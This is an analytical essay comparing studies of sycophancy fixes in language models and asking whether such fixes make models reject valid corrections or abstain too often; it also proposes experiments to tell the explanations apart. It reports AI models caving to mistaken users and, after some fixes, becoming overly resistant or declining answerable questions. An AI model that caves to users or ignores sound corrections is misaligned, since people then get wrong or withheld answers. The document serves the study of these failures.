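No published controlled test appears to have examined whether a deployed chatbot became less willing to accept valid corrections after a sycophancy fix. Such a test would need model versions from just before and just after the fix, with no other differences in training, and the system prompt used with each. Researchers would run both versions with both prompts, using the same style setting and no saved memories, to separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt.

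The researchers would ask each combination the same questions, then respond with doubt with no reason given, right and wrong assertions, and good and bad evidence. They would report the cave rate and the correction rate for each kind of message. Since many users complain of unprovoked disagreement, the test should also include conversations that open with true statements, as Buchan's did. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading could score the tone separately.

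In a hypothetical test with the old prompt, the old model corrects 80% of its mistakes after seeing good evidence, and the new model corrects 78%. With the new prompt, both correct only 60%. The prompt would then account for nearly all of the loss, and the developer could fix the problem without retraining. If the old model instead corrected 80% with either prompt and the new model 60%, training would be the cause.

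The level of reasoning also matters, since Lee's models corrected far more mistakes when they could reply at length. In its August 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs the model's safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most usage happens there. Tests of whether models correct mistakes should include those settings too.

OpenAI could run the full comparison because it has the intermediate versions of its models, while outsiders could run only part of it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available through its API, where developers can write their own system prompts. Researchers could have given GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same system prompt and the same corrections. That would remove the effect of ChatGPT's own prompts, but the two models differ in much more than their training against sycophancy.

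## What overshoot shows about what the model learned

The table compares the main cases and gives figures from before and after each fix where they exist. A change in abstention counts as blanket if right answers fall sharply along with wrong ones.

| Fix | Error it reduced | Useful behaviour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues: fine-tuning LLaMA2 against wrong suggestions | Accuracy under wrong suggestions: 7% → 20% | Right suggestions accepted: 35%, no baseline | Probably blanket |
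| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues: resist-only training, Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong after misleading arguments: 73% → 45% | Right after helpful arguments: 59% → 19% | Blanket |
| Balanced training of the same model | 73% → 38% | 59% → 60% | Selective |
| Ma and colleagues: anti-pressure DPO, Llama-3.1-8B, EX-FEVER | Caving: down 33 points | Corrections after a neutral note: down 54 points | Blanket |
| The same training, PopQA | Caving: down 42 points | Corrections after a neutral note: up 10 points | Selective |
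| Lee: steering one layer of Qwen3-4B | Cave rate: 6% → 0 | Correction rate: 14% → 2% | Blanket |
| Buchan: steering Llama-3-8B against agreement | Agreement with both sides of a topic: down 89% | Agreement with true statements: down 14 to 20% | Blanket but uneven |
| Shapira and colleagues: removing 1,000 weights from Llama-3.1-8B | Effect of users' wrong answers: down 35% | Effect of reliable sources' right answers: down 53% | Blanket |
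| TruthRL: rewards for Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | Wrong answers: 53% → 21% | Right answers: 32% → 31% | Selective |
| Jha and colleagues: the same rewards, Granite-3.3-2B | Wrong answers: 49% → 6% | Right answers: 45% → 15% | Blanket |
| OpenAI: training GPT-5 against sycophancy | Sycophantic replies: 14.5% → under 6% | Not published | Unknown |

### The argument from overshoot

The blanket cases suggest an argument about what those models learned:

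1. If a fix had taught a model to weigh evidence, the model would abandon fewer right answers and still accept good corrections.
2. Many fixed models abandon fewer right answers but also accept fewer good corrections.
3. So those models learned something cruder than weighing evidence.

Premises 1 and 2 show that the fix did not teach these models to weigh evidence. The phrase "something cruder" in the conclusion also assumes that the models learned a rule and that this rule caused the loss, which the premises don't establish. The argument also doesn't cover the selective cases.

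The cases don't support premise 2 equally well. The users who offered LLaMA2 the right answer gave no reason and said they were unsure, so some of its rejections may have been sensible. The EX-FEVER notes explained the relevant facts, so ignoring them is much harder to defend.

### Weighing evidence badly

A model might weigh evidence but give it too little weight. Let L be how many times likelier the evidence is if the other answer is right than if the model's own answer is. A model that gives the evidence weight w ends with

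odds of its own answer = earlier odds / L^w

where w = 1 is Bayes' rule and w = 0 means ignoring the evidence altogether.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives its own an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1. A source that is right 90% of the time supports the other answer, so L is 9. With w = 1, the model's confidence falls to 31% and it should switch. With w = 0.5, it falls only to 57%, so the model keeps its answer, just as it would with w = 0. If the source is right 99% of the time, confidence falls to 29% with w = 0.5 and the model switches, but with w = 0 it stays at 80%.

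A test that uses only one strength of evidence can't distinguish a model that underweights evidence from one that ignores it. Premise 1 is too strong because it describes a model that weighs evidence well.

This objection fits some cases better than others. The model that Yang and Yeung trained on sources' reliability switched only when reliability was about 0.1 higher than it should have needed to be, which looks like biased weighing of evidence. Their resist-only model updated on good evidence 1% of the time. If that model weighs evidence at all, it must give it so little weight that the weighing would hardly differ from a reflex in practice.

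### Expecting users to be wrong

In many training sets, every user who disputes an answer is wrong, so a model trained on them can reasonably come to expect this. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a chance from past cases by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. By this rule, after 300 objections that were all wrong, the chance that the next one is right is 1/302, or 0.3%. If a question had only two possible answers, an objection from a user who is almost always wrong would be evidence for the model's answer.

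Such a model could weigh evidence perfectly and still reject good corrections because its assumptions about who is offering them are wrong. The developer's unrepresentative sample of users would be at fault.

An expectation about users should not affect how the model treats other sources, though. Ma and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1 are mixed on this point. In algebra, corrections fell much more for notes presented as the user's claim than for neutral notes, which distrust of users would explain. On EX-FEVER, they fell about equally, which distrust of users would not explain unless the model attributed the neutral note to the user. It may have done so, because that note also arrived in a user's message.

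SMART is a better counterexample because its models accepted most correct suggestions, even though the users in its training seem to have always been wrong.

Researchers could also test whether the model begins to accept a user's corrections after that user has correctly pointed out nine mistakes in the conversation. If it does, it is not following a fixed rule. Continued rejection would be harder to interpret, because a model that counted those nine corrections together with the 300 wrong objections from training would estimate a 3% chance that the next one was right, and rejecting it would still be reasonable.

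### Losses without a learned rule

Shapira and colleagues' removal of weights shows directly that a model can overshoot without having learned a rule. Neither it nor Lee's steering vector involved training, yet both caused blanket losses. A blanket loss can therefore come from weakening parts of the model that both behaviours use.

Training might do the same, but shared parts don't make the loss inevitable. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained the same Llama model with the same methods on two sets of examples. Training on resist-only examples greatly reduced useful updating, while training on balanced examples did not reduce it. A plausible explanation is that weakening the shared parts is the easiest way to satisfy one-sided examples, but balanced examples penalise it.

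Vennemeyer and colleagues' *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found separate directions in a model's internal states for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true ones and praising the user. The researchers then removed the directions for one behaviour and tested whether they could still detect the others. In the later layers of Qwen3-30B, detection fell to chance only for the behaviour whose directions they had removed. In the early layers, removing the directions for one kind of agreement also made the other kind harder to detect, so the model seems to represent agreement in general before it separates the two kinds.

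These results don't settle whether caving to a mistaken user is separable from accepting a good correction. In the controlled tests, "genuine agreement" means agreeing with a user about something the model already gets right, whereas a correction concerns something it got wrong. A model could have separate signals for claims it classifies as true and claims it classifies as false, and still be unable to identify a good correction.

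The separation was also less clear in the more natural conversations of SYCON-Bench, where users build false assumptions into their questions over several turns. Steering Qwen3-30B with the false-agreement vector made it stop challenging the user 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the true-agreement vector. But the two vectors had similar effects on how often the model reversed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation.

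### A matter of degree

The contrast between a disposition and a surface heuristic may also be too sharp, since there is no obvious point where rules end and judgement begins. "Keep the answer when a user objects" is a crude rule. "Keep it unless the user gives a reason" is less crude, and "keep it unless the user gives a calculation that checks out" is close to weighing evidence.

It is more useful to ask how well a model separates good corrections from bad ones. A simple measure is

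discrimination = share of good corrections accepted − share of bad corrections accepted

A model that always or never switches its answer scores zero. The table gives this score in percentage points for two experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. A correction counts as good if it proposes the right answer. For Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' test, the table counts every wrong final answer after a misleading argument as acceptance of that argument.

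| Training | Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Tan and colleagues, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | −14 | +2 |
| Resist-only | −26 | +8 |
| Balanced | +22 | +16 |

Resist-only training made models more resistant across the board in both experiments, but it lowered discrimination in one and raised it slightly in the other. Tan and colleagues' resist-only model accepted only 14.4% of right answers, about twice its acceptance rate for wrong ones. A model can therefore become far too resistant overall while getting somewhat better at distinguishing when to give way.

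That increase could occur even if the model ignored the arguments. The good corrections concerned questions the model had got wrong, and it was probably less confident in those answers. If training made every answer harder to change, the least confident ones would still be the easiest to change.

Given these objections, a blanket loss shows only that the fix didn't produce well-calibrated updating across the cases tested. It doesn't show whether the cause was a reflex, too little weight on evidence, a false expectation about users, or damage to shared parts of the model.

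### When a model passes both halves of a test

A lack of overshoot also doesn't prove that a model has learned good judgement. Suppose a test contains only unsupported wrong assertions and reference notes that support the right answer. A model could get a perfect score by adopting any answer that comes with a reference note and otherwise keeping its own. That model would accept a forged note just as readily.

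Ma and colleagues' joint training shows how hard it is to exclude such a rule. On PopQA, it reduced Llama-3.1's caving by 47 points and increased corrections with both kinds of note. The words "reference note" can't be the whole cue, because the model also improved when the same text began with "I think". But the notes were passages of information, while the pressure messages were short assertions followed by "Are you sure?", so length, style or that closing question would still distinguish them. All the notes also supported the right answer. For TruthfulQA, a language model that had been given the right answer wrote the training notes.

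A model may also pass by relying on its own knowledge without assessing the user's argument. The balanced Llama-3.1-8B may have done this when it chose whichever answer it rated more probable.

Abstention tests have the same problem, since a model could pass many of them by declining to answer whenever a name looks obscure. To rule this out, a test needs to include questions the model can answer about obscure people and questions it can't answer about famous people.

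### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions if researchers change one thing at a time. The table simplifies them by assuming that each explanation operates alone.

| What the model learned or lost | Better evidence, same wording | The same claim from a textbook instead of a user |
|---|---|---|
| A reflex to keep disputed answers | No effect | Still rejected |
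| Too little weight on evidence | Strong evidence works, weak evidence doesn't | Accepted if the textbook is reliable enough |
| An expectation that users are wrong | Little effect if the evidence depends on the user's word | Accepted more often |
| Weaker shared parts | Smaller effect than before the fix | Smaller effect than before the fix |
| A cue such as "a note is attached" | No effect | Depends on the format |

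Researchers could vary the evidence while holding the wording fixed by changing one step in a worked solution. "Eight apples at $2 each cost $16" and "Eight apples at $2 each cost $18" have the same length and style, but only the first is correct. Researchers should pair both versions with every opening, such as "I think" and "Here is a reference note". A model that checks the calculation will treat the two versions differently, whatever the opening. For facts that the model can't check, researchers could vary the source's record instead, as Yang and Yeung did.

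Swapping sources is easier, and several researchers have tried it on models that hadn't been given a new fix. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* compares plain misleading cues with authoritative ones on 200 diagnostic cases. The plain cues lowered the accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude by 8 to 14.5 points, and the authoritative ones by 19 to 32.5. The chatbots evidently responded to signs of authority, but falling accuracy alone doesn't show whether they could tell a sound authority from an unsound one. To study overshoot, it is important to compare the same model before and after a fix, using sources that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

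The most direct test of the changed-expectation explanation would be to vary how often users are right in training. Researchers could train copies of a model on the same number of user objections, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them correct, and keep everything else the same. If the model learned how reliable users were, it would give up answers it held more firmly as the share of correct objections rose, a pattern that a fixed reflex would not produce.

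Resist-only and balanced training already provide two points on this scale, but they differ in other ways, such as the number of examples. The users who are right would also have to correct real mistakes, which they don't do in Wei, Huang and colleagues' data.

### Which untrained behaviours should improve?

If a fix teaches a general disposition, it should also reduce forms of sycophancy missing from the training data. The fine-tuned LLaMA2 that resisted some wrong suggestions still failed on a closely related form, giving up its answers when a user merely expressed doubt, so it hadn't learned to defend well-founded answers in general.

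Failure on a form of sycophancy more distant from the one trained against is weaker evidence about what the model learned, because different kinds of sycophancy may have different causes. When Shapira and colleagues removed the weights that supported deference on factual questions, they found no consistent change in whether models overpraised users' work or excessively validated their personal judgements. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly found that adding a praise vector changed praise far more than agreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed praise by 39 points on average and the more affected kind of agreement by 8. A model that still flatters users after training on factual disputes may therefore have learned a good disposition about facts.

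### Training a model to ignore suggestions

Some fixes aim for consistency instead of judgement. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained four of Google's open Gemma models and its larger Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond in the same way with and without a user's suggestion. They tried two methods:

- In the output-based method, the model first answers a plain question. The researchers then add a user's preference for a wrong option and fine-tune the model to give its original answer.
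- In the activation-based method, they train the model's internal states on the altered prompt to match its original states on the plain one. The training penalises the squared distance between the two, averaged over layers and over the words at the end that both prompts share.

The researchers first checked whether matching the internal states could work. Gemma 2 2B originally avoided the user's wrong answer on 49% of questions. Copying the states from the plain prompt into the altered one raised this to 86%, while training the model to match the states itself achieved 64%.

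Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts overall, and the output-based method did so without lowering accuracy on plain MMLU questions. But Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions. They say their evaluations were not exhaustive and warn that the models might learn to ignore too much information.

Complete consistency would be a blanket change by design, because the model would ignore every user suggestion, right or wrong. If such a model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly on its own, it would still answer only 70 correctly after a user suggested the right answer to all 100. Its accuracy on questions without suggestions would also be 70%, so a test using only those questions would show no loss.

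Testing the real models with correct suggestions would also show what they learned. A score above 70 would mean the model still used suggestions to some extent, and a score near 70 would suggest it ignored them. A score well below 70 would point to contrarianism, because the model would be abandoning answers it would otherwise have got right.

One of the researchers' examples shows why the choice of what to ignore matters. It adds the cue "A math expert usually answers (B)" to an arithmetic question. The cue is irrelevant when the question is 2 + 2, but it could be the best evidence available on a question the model can't answer.

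The two methods also changed the model's internals in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, output-based training moved the internal states for the two prompts further apart, while activation-based training hardly improved the measure that output-based training optimises. Two models with similar sycophancy scores may therefore have learned different things.

### Training tone alone

Sycophancy can also change when the training examples aren't about disagreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or accuracy. They fine-tuned five models on the rewrites, then tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

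Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on plain questions and by 11 points when users stated a wrong belief. In the analysis that compared questions with and without these beliefs, the increase was 6.8 points when users expressed neither a belief nor an emotion. So more than half of the 11-point increase would probably have occurred even if users had stated no belief, and only about 4 points seem specific to the belief.

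As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the damage, though the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

The experiment is relevant to overshoot because the developer meant to teach the models only a tone. The models may have learned from pretraining that warm speakers avoid contradicting people, so making them warmer also made them more agreeable. A fix that makes a model colder might reduce sycophancy through the same association, without improving the model's judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models only on users' wrong beliefs, so their results don't show whether the cold models would accept correct ones.

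Their scoring also excluded refusals, except on the conspiracy questions, where a refusal counted as correct. A model that declined its hardest questions would have looked more accurate, so this measure can't detect over-abstention.

### What evaluators can infer from a lower score

A lower sycophancy score is evidence that a model makes the tested mistake less often with the tested kind of message. Evaluators still need to check the model's first answers, because a model that refuses to answer has no answer to abandon. If the model also accepts correct suggestions as often as before, they can conclude that the fix preserved some of its useful updating. To conclude that it responds to the quality of evidence, they need to test it with good and bad evidence worded the same way.

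General benchmarks are a poor substitute for these tests. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and a set of maths problems, but made more mistakes in open-ended conversation. Ordinary benchmark questions don't include a user's opinions or corrections, so they can't show whether a model has changed how readily it accepts them.

Reports of a lower hallucination score should also give the share of right answers the model lost. When Llama answered without documents, TruthRL removed 61% of its wrong answers and only 3% of its right ones, so the model was far more selective than one that declined at random. Granite lost 88% of its wrong answers and 67% of its right ones, which means it declined far too often for most purposes. Its choices still seem somewhat better than random, but the test had only about 100 questions.

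Evaluators can judge a model unfit for release for rejecting good corrections without knowing why it rejects them, but the cause matters more for fixing it. A model that expects users to be wrong needs training examples in which users are sometimes right, while an overconfident one needs better calibration. If the model relies on a cue such as an attached note, training it on additional accurate notes would only strengthen that reliance.
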